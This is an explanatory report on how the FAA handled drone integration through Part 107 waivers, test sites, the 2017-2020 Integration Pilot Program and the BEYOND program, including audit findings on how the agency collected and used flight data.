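# What federal pilot programs for drone integration taught regulators

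## How drones get permission to fly in the United States

In this report, a drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with its controls and radio links. Official documents call it an unmanned or uncrewed aircraft system (UAS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. In 2017 it began the Integration Pilot Program, in which state, local and tribal governments worked with companies to fly drones in ways the ordinary rules forbade. Part of the program's purpose was to speed up approvals that other operators had to seek case by case. A successor program, BEYOND, followed in October 2020.

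### Two hazards

In 2012, Congress directed the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace system, the network of airports, aircraft and air traffic control that crewed aviation already used. Drones were legally aircraft, so a commercial operator needed an airworthiness certificate for the drone and a pilot certificate for the person flying it. Operators also had to follow flight rules that have required pilots to "see and avoid other aircraft" since 1968. Remote pilots could not comply, because the FAA interpreted this duty as requiring a view from inside the aircraft.

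The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), which introduced the first general rule for small drones, describes two dangers that concerned the agency. The operator on the ground may not see a crewed aircraft in time to prevent a collision. The control link may also fail, or the drone may fly out of radio range. Nobody would then be steering the drone, and it could come down on people or property.

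A falling drone does much less damage than a falling light aircraft because it is much lighter. A small drone weighs less than 55 pounds at takeoff, while a typical light aircraft weighs between 1,300 and 6,000. Low weight offers less protection in a midair collision, where the people at risk are in the other aircraft. The risk of collision was the main reason for the limit on flying out of sight, the strictest in the 2016 rule. Several companies and farm groups argued that they should be free to fly as far as they liked over private land. The FAA answered that landowners can keep people off their land but have little power to keep aircraft out of the air above it.

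### What Part 107 allowed

Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones, took effect in August 2016. It let anyone aged 16 or over who passed a knowledge test and a security check fly a drone weighing under 55 pounds for work, without an airworthiness certificate. The FAA put the cost of qualifying at about $150.

In exchange the pilot accepted a set of limits. The drone had to stay below 400 feet, or within 400 feet of a structure, and under 100 miles per hour. It had to give way to all other aircraft, and in the controlled airspace around busier airports the pilot needed permission from air traffic control. One pilot could fly only one drone at a time. Three further prohibitions did most to shape what the industry asked for next:

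- no flight at night;
- no flight over people outside the operation, unless they were under a roof or in a stationary vehicle that would protect them;
- no flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning flight in which the remote pilot cannot see the drone with unaided eyes.

In 2021, the FAA relaxed its limits on flying drones at night and over people. Pilots still need special permission to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The agency proposed a rule for routine BVLOS flight, Part 108, in August 2025. The final version was still under White House review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

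### Line of sight and the people who keep it

Many commenters on the draft of Part 107 thought technology could already replace the pilot's eyes. The FAA reviewed their suggestions and found that each solved only part of the problem. A narrow lens on the drone's camera cuts off the peripheral vision people use to notice approaching aircraft, while a wide lens spreads the camera's pixels over so much of the view that another aircraft has to be close before it fills enough of them to be noticed. Collision-warning equipment of the kind airliners carry detects only aircraft with a working transponder, a device that answers radar signals. Software that keeps the drone within a set area protects against terrain but not against other aircraft, such as a passing helicopter. Technology that would do the whole job, letting a drone or its operator notice other aircraft and keep clear of them, is generally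 called detect and avoid.

FAA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the industry had not yet built detect-and-avoid equipment small, light and power-efficient enough for small drones (GAO, *Drones*, 2023). The task is harder at low altitude, where trees and buildings block a sensor's view and produce false reports. There was also no agreed industry standard against which the FAA could judge a device.

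Operators without such equipment can use a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the drone or the sky around it and warns the pilot. Under Part 107, an observer needs no certificate but does not extend the drone's range, because the pilot must also stay close enough to see the drone. Ranchers, roofers and broadcasters asked the FAA to allow relays of observers, each taking over as the previous one lost sight of the drone. The FAA refused to allow this generally because an observer would have to describe a danger and the pilot would have to avoid it without seeing it, and the delay could itself cause an accident. Operators could still apply for special permission to use relays.

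Observers are a commercial problem because longer flights need more of them. Some commenters in 2016 wanted a fixed limit, from 1,000 feet to 3 miles, on how far a drone could fly from the person watching it. If an observer can follow a drone for one mile in either direction, a 30-mile power line takes fifteen observers, or one crew that sets up in fifteen places. Such distances are common in the industry. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions inspections that stretch for dozens of miles. Farm groups made a similar complaint about large fields, where keeping the drone in sight means landing, moving and taking off again. The line-of-sight rule also limits how many customers a delivery drone can reach, as Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* points out. Much of the economic case for drones depends on removing the observers along the route, who are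 there for safety.

### The routes around a prohibition

An operator who wants to do something the rules forbid can request permission in several ways. Which one applies depends on who is flying, how much the drone weighs and whether the operator is being paid to carry cargo.

| Route | Who uses it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 waiver | Operators of drones under 55 pounds | Leave to depart from named limits, such as daylight or line of sight, on stated conditions |
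| Exemption | Operators whose flights fall under other parts of the regulations, including delivery and some farm work | Formal release from a regulation for which no waiver is available |
| Certificate of waiver or authorization | Chiefly government bodies, such as police and fire departments, flying as "public aircraft" | Authority to fly outside Part 107 |
| Air carrier certificate under Part 135 | Companies that deliver other people's goods for pay, BVLOS | The legal standing of a small cargo airline |
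| Type certificate | Manufacturers | Approval of the aircraft's design |

Delivery has its own row because Part 107 bars the FAA from waiving the line-of-sight rule for a small drone that carries another person's property for pay, though the agency can waive it for one that inspects a pipeline. A delivery company therefore has to go through the same five-phase certification as an operator of crewed aircraft, and must first obtain exemptions from requirements that don't make sense for drones, such as keeping the flight manual on board. GAO reported that by September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests for these certificates and issued four, to Wing, UPS Flight Forward, Amazon and Zipline. The total reached seven in 2025, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).

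Type certification moved even more slowly. The FAA examines the aircraft's design and components and evaluates how it performs in a wide range of conditions. The agency announced in September 2020 that it would take applications for some drones, and it approved the first, Matternet's M2 delivery drone, two years later. One company representative complained to GAO that the process took three to five years, long enough for the equipment under review to become outdated. Congress has since created another route, the Section 927 waiver. The lawyers Ellman, Forro and Causbie note that an applicant cannot pursue this waiver and an exemption at the same time.

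### Who has to prove what

The FAA may grant a Part 107 waiver if it finds that the operation "can safely be conducted" under the waiver's terms. The applicant has to supply the grounds for that finding, in practice through two documents. A concept of operations describes the flight and its location, limits and procedures. A hazard and risk analysis lists what could go wrong and what the operator will do about it. The FAA expects more data for a larger departure from the rules, so a flight over a crowded city requires far more data than one over empty country. The FAA may also attach its own conditions to the waiver.

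The burden of proof lies with the applicant throughout. If nobody knows whether a flight is safe, the answer is no.

The FAA deliberately left the test this open. In 2016, one commenter, a company called NetMoby, urged the agency to set specific standards at the outset or face a flood of requests. The FAA declined, saying that applicants might propose safety measures based on technology that did not yet exist, and that detailed criteria could exclude them. This argument was reasonable, but the FAA did receive the flood of requests that NetMoby had warned about.

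In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, the FAA received 17,098 requests for Part 107 waivers. GAO reports that the agency approved 3,492 (about 20 percent), denied 10,712 (about 63 percent), and partially approved 97. Applicants withdrew or the FAA canceled the other 2,797. FAA officials told GAO that most of the denied requests lacked complete information.

These figures suggest that thousands of applicants either did not understand what the FAA wanted or could not provide it. They do not show how hard it was to get permission for the operations that mattered most commercially, because they cover every kind of Part 107 waiver and do not separate flights beyond visual line of sight from, say, night flights. A denial for missing information also does not mean that the FAA found the flight dangerous.

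Interviews point toward the first explanation. Of the 15 industry representatives GAO spoke to, nine said the FAA had not made clear how applicants could satisfy the agency, and ten said they had received conflicting information or opinions from different FAA offices. One representative's company had a waiver to fly a large drone beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), then learned that it could no longer use that drone for the job. The FAA told the company to apply again by another route, but a day later advised against it because a different office would refuse. By the time GAO heard about the case, the drone had been on the ground for months. The group was small, and GAO chose its members partly because they had taken part in FAA pilot programs and advisory committees. But that made them unusually experienced applicants, and newcomers are unlikely to have found the process easier.

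GAO also reviewed the FAA's guidance, which asked applicants to describe in detail how they would avoid collisions but gave no examples of acceptable methods. One applicant described the process as trial and error, in which applicants proposed a safety measure and waited to find out whether it was good enough. In 2022, an advisory committee on BVLOS flight suggested that the FAA use operations it had already approved to publish standard scenarios that others could copy. FAA officials agreed that this could help but had taken no steps toward it when GAO reported in January 2023. By August 2025, the FAA had added a video and a list of guiding questions, but GAO still considered its recommendation open because the FAA had not explained to applicants how its various offices review a request.

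In response to the complaint, FAA officials said they could not tell applicants what would be acceptable for new and complex flights because they were still working that out. For instance, they had no standard for detect and avoid. The agency needed evidence, largely from flights, before it could set requirements, but those flights needed its permission and it had no requirements to judge them by.

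### Permit first, write the rule afterwards

Waivers might have broken this circle. In 2016 the FAA planned to study which limits operators most often asked to waive and what equipment they used, and to compare the conditions it had imposed with accident reports and inspectors' observations. Seven years later GAO found that the FAA had no formal process for drawing lessons from the applications, and that its database had no searchable field for identifying the more complex operations. As of March 2026 the FAA was still not analyzing its waiver reviews for this purpose, according to GAO. It had therefore learned much less than it could have from several thousand approvals.

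The pilot programs started from the same idea, which was to let a limited number of operators fly under conditions in ways the rules otherwise prohibited, and then use the results to write general rules. The FAA calls its method "crawl-walk-run", meaning that it starts with small operations that yield data without disrupting the rest of aviation. The FAA's *The UAS Integration Pilot Program* (2020) gives the program's overarching goal as helping the agency write new rules, policy and guidance. Participants were to report flight paths, the state of the radio link and any departure from the plan, so that the FAA could compare what the drones did with what their operators had said they would do and see whether the safety measures had worked.

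The conditions that make an early flight safe enough to permit also limit what regulators can learn from it. A ten-mile flight with observers posted along the route tests the observers, but it shows less about how the drone would fare without them.

Nicholas Flom ran the Northern Plains test site in North Dakota, whose team was one of the ten in the program. According to Aviation Today's *AUVSI 2019* (2019), he told an industry conference a year into the program that it would succeed only if operators beyond the first ten teams could repeat what those teams had done, and do it on a larger scale.

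## The test sites and the Integration Pilot Program, 2013 to 2020

### The test sites

Before the Integration Pilot Program began, the FAA could already gather evidence on unusual drone flights through test sites, which the 2012 law on drone integration required it to set up. Companies and public bodies could use the sites to try out aircraft and equipment in ways the ordinary rules did not allow. The agency chose six public institutions in 2013, including Virginia Tech and the University of Alaska Fairbanks, and added New Mexico State University in 2016. Each site held certificates of waiver or authorization, which let government bodies fly outside Part 107. A manufacturer could pay a site to fly its drone under one of these certificates, which was often quicker than asking the FAA for its own permission.

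Between April 2015 and the end of 2018, the sites logged 14,917 test flights, according to GAO's *FAA Could Better Leverage Test Site Program to Advance Drone Integration* (2020). The yearly total peaked at 6,008 in 2016 and fell to 2,788 by 2018. FAA officials attributed the decline partly to Part 107, which let many operators test small drones without a site's help. The sites only had to log flights made under their certificates, so the true total was higher.

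For each logged flight, the sites told the FAA how long it lasted, whether it involved anything complex, such as BVLOS flight, and whether there was an accident or incident. They also submitted quarterly and annual reports summarizing their customers' research. FAA officials told GAO that the agency could require the operating and safety data attached to a certificate, but that without paying, it could not tell a site what to study or obtain other research data. They cited the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars federal agencies from spending money Congress has not appropriated and, with narrow exceptions, from accepting free services.

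The FAA did not cover the sites' running costs, so the sites depended on user fees, state money and research contracts. Customers therefore chose most of the experiments. Much of the sites' work was still relevant to questions the FAA cared about, including detect and avoid, radio links and the injuries a drone can cause when it hits someone. But if the agency noticed a gap in the evidence, it had to find money before it could ask a site to fill that gap.

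The FAA also made little use of the data it did receive. In 2016 it intended to analyze the flight logs for trends by September and share the results with industry, but three years later it still had no plan for analyzing them. GAO found only a few cases in which test-site data had directly informed the agency's decisions. In one, the FAA used a research project at a test site to develop a noise standard, but those data did not come from the flight logs. GAO suggested combining the records of accidents and lost radio links with data on the drone model, time of day and other conditions to find out which flights carried more risk. FAA officials agreed that this could work in theory. They said they had concentrated until then on meeting the requirements of the 2012 law.

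FAA staff learned from the sites in less formal ways. After the sites flew safely under a certificate covering uncontrolled airspace across most of the country, the agency felt confident enough to give other operators more flexible certificates too.

The sites also helped their customers build safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe in a given setting. The FAA generally requires one for any large departure from the rules. One insurance company spent more than a year with the Virginia site on a case for flying over people and out of the pilot's sight. The work included dozens of experiments, some of them on the risk that a drone would abruptly lose power above a house. In November 2018 the FAA allowed the company to make such flights in sparsely populated communities nationwide.

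GAO recommended that the FAA write a plan for analyzing the test-site data and tell the public more about the research. The FAA agreed partly with the first recommendation and fully with the second. GAO reported that the FAA had taken steps on both by January 2023.

### A three-year program with no budget

President Trump ordered the Integration Pilot Program in a memorandum of October 25, 2017. The FAA published the program's objectives two weeks later, and Congress wrote it into law in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, after the teams had started work.

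The FAA's objectives were mostly commercial. The agency wanted to speed up low-altitude drone flights, give businesses immediate opportunities, remove obstacles to wider use and get communities talking about how to balance local and national interests. Congress put technical work first, asking the program to test and validate new kinds of BVLOS flight in a controlled environment, with attention to detect and avoid, control links, navigation, weather and human factors. It also asked for work on safety and security near people and critical infrastructure, help for the American drone industry, and good models for sharing decisions between the federal government and local governments.

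According to its final report of July 2021, the FAA merged these eight objectives into three "success areas": flying safely among other aircraft, understanding the effects on communities, and informing its own policy. It set no numerical target for any of them. For example, it aimed to build up "sufficient flight experience" to inform policy, but did not define how much experience, or what kind, would be sufficient.

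In May 2018 the Transportation Department chose ten teams for the Integration Pilot Program, each led by a government or other public body. Three included FAA test sites, in Alaska, North Dakota and Virginia. Nine teams stayed to the end, and together they represented 36 operating environments.

| Lead participant | Main uses of drones |
|---|---|
| University of Alaska Fairbanks | Pipeline inspection, medical deliveries |
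| Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma | Ranch and farm work, tornado damage, weather research |
| Innovation and Entrepreneurship Investment Authority, Virginia | Package delivery, disaster assessment, power lines |
| Kansas Department of Transportation | Power lines, airport inspection, farming |
| Memphis-Shelby County Airport Authority | Aircraft inspection, checks for debris and along fences |
| North Carolina Department of Transportation | Medical and food delivery, disaster response |
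| North Dakota Department of Transportation | Power lines, bridges, emergency management |
| City of Reno, Nevada | Defibrillator delivery, river rescue |
| City of San Diego, California | Police response, medical and food delivery |

The tenth team, under the Lee County Mosquito Control District in Florida, withdrew for lack of money. GAO noted that the teams received no federal funding for the program, so they and their commercial partners had to pay for everything. This probably influenced which flights they made, because a company has much more reason to pay for flights that could become a delivery business than for an experiment that mainly produces information for a regulator.

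The teams also had little time. The program's three years began on the date of the memorandum, but the FAA took more than six months to choose the teams. That left them less than two and a half years before the program closed on October 25, 2020, the end date listed on the FAA's web page *UAS Integration Pilot Program*. The pandemic disrupted the last seven months, slowing some operations while other teams flew missions in response to it.

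Team members were still subject to the FAA's rules. A team had to describe its routes, drop points and safety measures, and the FAA weighed them against the density of the population below and the complexity of the airspace. It then issued the same waivers, exemptions and certificates that other operators could apply for. The advantage of taking part was direct contact with FAA staff, who could tell a team early whether a proposed safety measure was likely to work. The FAA also acknowledged in its final report that it tended to approve requests faster in areas that would help it make policy.

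### What the teams flew

By the time the program ended, the teams had made more than 21,000 flights, with no recorded injuries or property damage. Package delivery accounted for 15,129 of them, or about seven in ten. The teams delivered far fewer packages than that, because the FAA's count includes training flights and empty return legs. Infrastructure inspection apparently accounted for 2,856 flights. The police department in Chula Vista, California, made most of the rest.

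In 2019, 62 percent of the program's flights took place under Part 107 without a waiver, so anyone with an ordinary remote pilot certificate could legally have made them outside the program. Another 29 percent included advanced operations, such as flight over people or BVLOS. The FAA took these figures as a sign that its rules already allowed most drone flights, while more complex ones needed new rules. But the figures also depend on what operators had permission to fly. A team waiting for a waiver can make ordinary flights in the meantime, which raises the share that needed no waiver. The 62 percent is therefore weak evidence of what operators would have flown if they had been free to choose.

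Congress had put BVLOS flight first among the technical problems, and the figures for it are harder to interpret. An appendix to the final report says that 5 percent of flights, or a little over 1,000, "supported advanced BVLOS operations". Yet the hospital deliveries in Raleigh, North Carolina, which the FAA describes as BVLOS flights, would by themselves make up nearly 8 percent of all flights. The FAA must have meant something narrower by "advanced", perhaps flight without visual observers, but it did not define the term.

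### Hospital deliveries in Raleigh

North Carolina's team flew medical specimens across the WakeMed hospital campus in Raleigh, using drones from Matternet and the delivery company UPS Flight Forward. The route ran from an outpatient surgery center over a city street to the hospital's laboratories. Ambulance helicopters used the same airspace, so the team had to coordinate flights with them. Because the hospital was paying for deliveries, UPS Flight Forward needed an air carrier certificate, which the FAA granted in September 2019.

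The team made 1,663 flights. Average delivery time fell from an hour by ground courier to three minutes, and patients got their results sooner. By the end of the program, WakeMed's medical director of innovation called the flights a routine part of the surgery center's day. The FAA's figure of 6,648 patients served is less reliable. It is almost exactly four patients per flight, which suggests that someone multiplied the number of flights by an assumed average.

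The deliveries showed that a drone could keep to a schedule in a city, over people and near helicopters. The setting helped a great deal, because the route was short and fixed and the team could learn where the helicopters would be by talking to their operators. A company elsewhere in the city could not assume it would have either advantage.

In 2020 the drone delivery company Zipline flew a longer route in the same state, carrying protective equipment, testing supplies and medication for the hospital group Novant Health 14 miles each way between Concord and Huntersville. It made 16 flights a day. Waivers allowed it to fly over people and beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), but it still relied on visual observers to watch the sky.

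### Police drones in Chula Vista

San Diego's team included the police department of Chula Vista, a nearby city. The department sent drones to emergency calls so that officers could see a scene before they reached it. The FAA gave the department one certificate for flying several drones at once and another for flying low and close to people and objects. By October 2020 the department had flown 3,900 missions, including flights at night, over people and beyond visual line of sight. In 986 cases, about a quarter, the drone made it unnecessary to send a patrol car.

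The FAA reported that the drones arrived in 110 seconds on average, compared with six minutes for the department's most urgent calls without drones and about 17 minutes for the next category. These averages cover different kinds of calls, because the 110 seconds applies only when the drone arrived first, which leaves out calls where a patrol car was closer or the drone was slow. A drone flying straight over traffic is very likely faster than a car, but the figures probably exaggerate the difference.

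Chula Vista's legal position also made its program hard for companies to copy. A police department can fly as a public aircraft operator, certifying its own drones and taking responsibility for the risk of failure, while a private company doing the same job would need the FAA's approval. The FAA still expected Chula Vista's data to help it judge future requests from private operators, and figures on how often a drone fails over a city should apply to them too.

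### Power lines in Kansas and a pipeline in Alaska

Inspection teams had the strongest commercial reason to fly without observers. They work along power lines and pipelines that can run for hundreds of miles, where the FAA considered both human observers and ground radar impractical.

For its power-line flights, the Kansas team equipped its drones with a receiver for ADS-B, the signal many aircraft use to broadcast their position. The drones also had an onboard detect-and-avoid system because some aircraft do not broadcast. With these and other precautions, the team received FAA approval and flew more than 150 miles beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

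Alaska's team used radars on the ground and sensors on the drone. It inspected a remote five-mile stretch of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline near Fairbanks as the first phase of a plan to fly longer distances. The pipeline is about 800 miles long, so if each set of radars covered five miles, the operator would need about 160 sets to inspect all of it, or would have to keep moving the equipment. Observers pose much the same problem.

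These few flights came closer than any others in the program to what Congress had asked for. A total of 150 miles is a useful demonstration that the equipment can work. But encounters with other aircraft are rare at low altitude over empty country, so a detect-and-avoid system may have had little to detect in that distance. The FAA does not report how many aircraft the Kansas or Alaska systems detected or missed.

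### Strong safety cases for particular places

In its final report, the FAA wrote that the teams had produced "sufficient data to support strong safety cases", but that no operator had found a comprehensive BVLOS solution by the end of the program. Operators had tested radar, optical and acoustic sensors but had not supplied suitable safety cases for using such technology to make BVLOS flight repeatable on a large scale.

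The data were good enough to support FAA decisions about individual places. In Raleigh the agency approved a known route over a known campus, and in Alaska it approved five miles of remote pipeline. But the FAA also warned in its findings that operators have to keep building new safety cases for the circumstances of each environment. A large delivery or inspection business would need a safety case that holds in places nobody has studied individually, and none of the teams produced one.

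Part of the difficulty was cost. According to the FAA, ground and airborne systems existed that could meet the safety requirement, but they could be too expensive for many operators. The standard was also imprecise. A drone has to stay "well clear" of crewed aircraft, but the FAA conceded that nobody had put a number on that distance, so an operator could hardly prove that its drone stayed far enough away. Years after the program ended, in a report from fiscal year 2026, GAO was still recommending that the FAA establish clear roles and technical milestones to ensure that drones can detect and avoid other aircraft.

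The teams made more progress on the other hazard that had worried the FAA in 2016, a drone that loses its radio link or falls on someone. North Dakota's team used a parachute-equipped drone to watch the crowds at a college football game, and the FAA concluded that parachutes meeting published standards were a workable way to protect people below. The agency also developed, with advice from phone companies and chipmakers, measures of how well a cellular network can carry a drone's control signals, such as how often the link is available and how long a command takes to arrive. Teams tested what their drones did when the link failed. Operators can study these hazards by dropping a drone or switching off its link, but evidence about midair collisions is harder to get because it depends on other aircraft happening to fly nearby.

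The FAA recommended replacing its waivers and exemptions with permanent rules and certifications. Handling requests one at a time was cumbersome for everyone and limited how many flights could take place. The agency also recommended giving applicants clear guidance on what it expected. Applicants were still asking for this when GAO interviewed them for its 2023 report.

The FAA was less specific about the flight data. It said it had collected a large volume of information that was valuable for policy, but that it needed a more focused way of collecting it. Much of the companies' data was proprietary, and the agency had to work out how to share it without exposing trade secrets. The FAA said the combined data mainly showed how operators planned to use drones. That helps a regulator decide which rules to write first, but to decide how strict those rules should be, it also needs to know how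 often things go wrong and under what conditions.

### Asking the neighbors

The teams also had to find out what the public thought of the drones, and they reported 12,883 comments. About 30 percent expressed general support, 11 percent expressed general opposition, and 20 percent concerned business or the economy. Safety and privacy each came up in 7 percent of comments and security in 5 percent. Noise and visual disturbance together accounted for only 1 percent. People tended to favor uses with an obvious public benefit, such as disaster response.

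To gather comments, some teams posted surveys online, North Dakota's set up an information booth at a football game, and Virginia's knocked on doors in the neighborhoods where Wing, its delivery partner, planned to fly. Virginia's team recorded more than 2,700 conversations and rated 86 percent of the comments as positive.

These numbers are a poor guide to public opinion. The people who commented were not a random sample, and the teams asking the questions wanted approval for their flights. The teams were also trying to win people over. The practices the FAA recommended to other operators included public demonstrations, local partnerships and messages stressing the benefits of drones. A resident who has just heard the case for drone delivery may answer differently from one who has lived under a flight path for a year. The low figure for noise is especially weak evidence, because many commenters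 had probably never had drones fly regularly over their homes. The FAA recognized the inconsistency between teams and said it would consider helping to run surveys of its own.

The comments were more useful for adjusting particular services. Feedback from residents of Christiansburg, Virginia, and Holly Springs, North Carolina, influenced what the drones carried and which businesses joined as partners. San Diego's team asked people which uses they would welcome most, and its flights matched their answers.

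Some of the claims about public benefit also came from interested parties. Reno's team tested delivering defibrillators to people in cardiac arrest, and the final report includes an estimate from Flirtey, a drone delivery company, that this could raise the survival rate from 10 to 40 percent. The Memphis team had more direct evidence. It worked with FedEx on 690 flights to test inspecting parked aircraft, and inspection time fell from three hours to 20 minutes.

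### The Inspector General's audit

The senior minority members of the House transportation committee and its aviation subcommittee asked the Transportation Department's Inspector General to examine the program and how the FAA planned to use the results. The audit was published on April 27, 2022. The security news site HSToday reported that the Inspector General found the FAA had made progress, but the results fell short of what participants and industry had expected.

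The auditors attributed the shortfall to planning, data requirements and the way the FAA was organized. The agency's final report supports the first two explanations. The FAA had started with eight broad objectives and no measure of when it had met them, and it concluded only at the end that it needed more focused data. Test-site staff and GAO had encountered similar problems earlier. GAO published its criticism of the unanalyzed flight logs in January 2020, nine months before the pilot program ended.

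Participants complained most about coordination. A request for a complex flight could involve several FAA offices, and teams told the auditors that dealing with all of them was frustrating. Turnover among FAA staff made this worse, presumably because teams had to explain their operations again to each new official. The auditors also recognized that the complexity of some proposed flights made it hard for the agency to balance safety and innovation.

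Nearly three months before the audit appeared, the FAA (2022) sent Congress a report on how it was aligning its drone programs to apply lessons from each to the others and avoid duplication. The Inspector General agreed that the FAA had built some of the pilot's lessons into its successor, BEYOND. But the problems that had held back the pilot remained, and the auditors could not tell when BVLOS flight would become economically viable nationwide.

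One of the audit's six recommendations was that the FAA look for better ways for its offices to work together when approving new drone technology. In response, GAO reported, the agency formed a team from three of its branches to improve the exemption process and began reviewing its regular meetings to make sure the right people received the right information in time. The Inspector General also called for new performance measures to track progress, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Unmet Challenges* (2022). In an opinion piece, sUAS News' *AAAC, and BEYOND, The No-Confidence Game* (2022), Patrick Egan, a drone journalist and longtime critic of the FAA, attacked the agency for still needing advice on setting goals and milestones a decade after Congress had told it to integrate drones. He also repeated an objection he had first made in 2018, that a program with ten winners was too limited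 for a country the size of the United States.

The FAA accepted all six recommendations and planned to carry them out by the end of 2022. In its defense, it said the pilot had been exploratory and had dealt with quickly changing technology while the agency was still learning how to integrate drones safely.

This defense has some merit, because an agency that is exploring cannot always know in advance which measurements will matter, and a rigid plan written in 2017 might have missed the most useful findings. It is a weaker excuse for the lack of analysis afterwards, because an exploratory program has little value unless somebody works out what it found. In its 2023 report on the pilot, GAO gave the FAA full marks for collecting information but only partial marks for analyzing it. The agency had relied largely on lessons that the teams identified themselves. Those lessons applied to particular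 sites, and only the FAA could compare them and draw conclusions for the whole program. Officials said that staff and managers had assessed the lessons before publishing them in the final report, but they could not give GAO any documents describing in detail how they did this.

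## The BEYOND program, 2020 to 2026

BEYOND began on October 26, 2020, the day after the Integration Pilot Program closed. The FAA planned to run BEYOND for four years. All nine of the pilot's remaining teams continued into it except San Diego's, which had included the Chula Vista police.

### A narrower aim

The pilot had ended without a general solution for flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and the FAA made finding one the main goal of BEYOND. According to HSToday, the agency wanted BVLOS flights that were repeatable, scalable and economically viable. That meant overcoming the pilot's two obstacles, the need for a separate safety case for each place and the need for observers along each route.

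According to the program's web page, FAA's *BEYOND*, the wider purpose was to get operators flying under established rules rather than waivers. To write such rules, the agency wanted data for performance-based standards, which specify what a drone must be able to do and let the manufacturer decide how. The teams would also keep collecting local people's views and measuring the social and economic benefits of drones.

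The pilot's goals had been so vague that no team could fail to meet them. For BEYOND, the FAA set six performance targets for flight operations, at least one of which was precise. A team had to make eight BVLOS flights in one month without a visual observer, then fly more in the months that followed. Eight was a low number, since Zipline had made twice as many flights in a day for Novant Health in 2020, although with observers watching the sky. But to reach it, a team had to persuade the FAA that it could do without observers and then fly that way regularly.

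Alongside BEYOND, the FAA ran the Partnership for Safety Plan, in which seven companies worked directly with the agency instead of through a state, city or tribe. Some companies belonged to both, including Zipline, which was on North Carolina's BEYOND team.

### What the teams had to report

The FAA had concluded from the pilot that it needed a more focused way of collecting data, so it developed a set of standard forms. It described them in *Supporting Statement A*, a 2021 application to the White House budget office for clearance. Staff from eight FAA programs had worked out which data each office needed and whether anyone already collected them. Operators had been sending monthly flight data to different offices depending on which kind of permission they held. BEYOND's participants would submit everything once, and the program's staff would pass on what each office needed.

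| Form | How often | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly flight report | Monthly | Operational, training and flight-check flights |
| Maintenance report | Monthly | Unscheduled repairs |
| Flight anomaly report | After an event | Unplanned events that fell short of an accident or incident |
| Aircraft characteristics report | Once per drone, and again after changes | The drone's type, weight and performance |
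| Semi-annual report | Twice a year | A written account of flights, lessons and problems |
| Societal and economic reports | Twice a year | Costs and benefits, before and after drones |
| Community engagement report | Twice a year | Outreach to residents and their responses |

The teams could also submit test data, and they had to write a final report when they finished or explain why if they withdrew. From this, the FAA hoped to learn how reliable detect-and-avoid systems and radio links were, which hazards arose, and how much risk each posed.

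The monthly flight report records the amount of flying against which accidents and other problems can be measured. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Monthly Flight Reports User Guide* (2024) describes the form as revised in October 2024. By the tenth of each month, an operator enters the number of flights and flight hours for each drone. The operator also reports how many flights led to an accident, an incident or an intervention, such as the pilot calling the drone back because it was behaving oddly. If a drone had to land immediately to get out of the airspace, the operator explains the cause and what it has done to prevent a repeat. Operators flying under an exemption fill in a longer version, listing each loss of communication or control that lasted more than six seconds and how it ended.

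One page of the form addresses a question about midair collisions that the pilot program left open. The operator records each encounter in which the drone came within 6,000 feet horizontally and 500 feet vertically of a crewed aircraft, including the closest distance between the two and whether a visual observer or a sensor spotted the crewed aircraft. The operator also notes whether the sensor relied on the aircraft's own broadcasts or could detect aircraft that weren't broadcasting, and counts automatic and manual avoidance maneuvers separately. With enough of these records, the FAA could compare observers with the technology meant to replace them. The records would still omit the most important cases, in which neither observers nor sensors noticed the aircraft.

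Neither version of the revised form has a field for how many flights were BVLOS or how many took place without an observer. An analyst would have to infer these numbers from the waiver or exemption the drone flew under. That may be impossible on the ordinary version, because the operator lists the drone's permissions on one page and its total flights on another. If a drone flew under two waivers in the same month, the form does not show how many flights it made under each.

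The semi-annual report collected qualitative information. The FAA's template for it, *BEYOND Semi-Annual Report*, has 12 headings. The lead participant described each mission, why the team flew it, any unexpected results, and what the team would do differently next time. It also reported changes to pilot training, maintenance and hardware, and named obstacles, especially ones the FAA could help remove. The FAA estimated that each report would take up to 80 hours to write, compared with one hour for a monthly flight report.

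The FAA used two matching forms to collect data on social and economic effects. On the first, *Legacy Societal and Economic Data* (2021), a delivery team described its service before drones, including the number of deliveries, minutes per delivery, customers served, and fuel and maintenance costs. The second, *UAS Societal and Economic Data* (2021), covered the service with drones and whether the area was urban, suburban or rural. The forms improved on the pilot, in which each team had chosen its own comparisons, by giving every team a common basis for comparison. They could not rule out other reasons for a change, such as a new road or a better dispatcher.

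The FAA was less ambitious about public opinion. It wrote a list of optional survey questions for the teams and planned only to tabulate the answers. Virginia Tech, which led the Virginia team, ran a more informative survey in Christiansburg in November 2020, a year after Wing began delivering there. It found that 87 percent of residents liked the idea of drone delivery and 89 percent were likely to use it. Unlike many people who had commented during the pilot, these residents had lived with the service. Surveys of the general population have found less support, so the FAA suggests that experience may have won residents over. But Christiansburg may also have been friendlier to drones from the start, and a single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

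### Most of the forms disappear

In November 2024, a month after the program's original four-year term ended, the FAA asked the budget office to approve a much smaller set of forms. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) BEYOND and Partnership for Safety Plan (PSP) Programs* (2024), the summary of that request, lists 19 collections as removed, three as modified and three as new. The agency kept the monthly flight report and the anomaly report, and added one for companies that supply operators with automated data services, such as drone traffic management. It dropped the maintenance, semi-annual, societal and community reports.

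The expected number of responses fell from 176,089 a year to 375. About 175,000 of the earlier responses were survey answers that the FAA had expected from the public, so the participants' hours are a better measure of the change. In 2021 the FAA expected the 15 participants in the two programs to spend about 4,600 hours a year on the forms, and the new estimate was 435. Most of the reduction came from the written reports, which accounted for more than 3,800 of the original hours.

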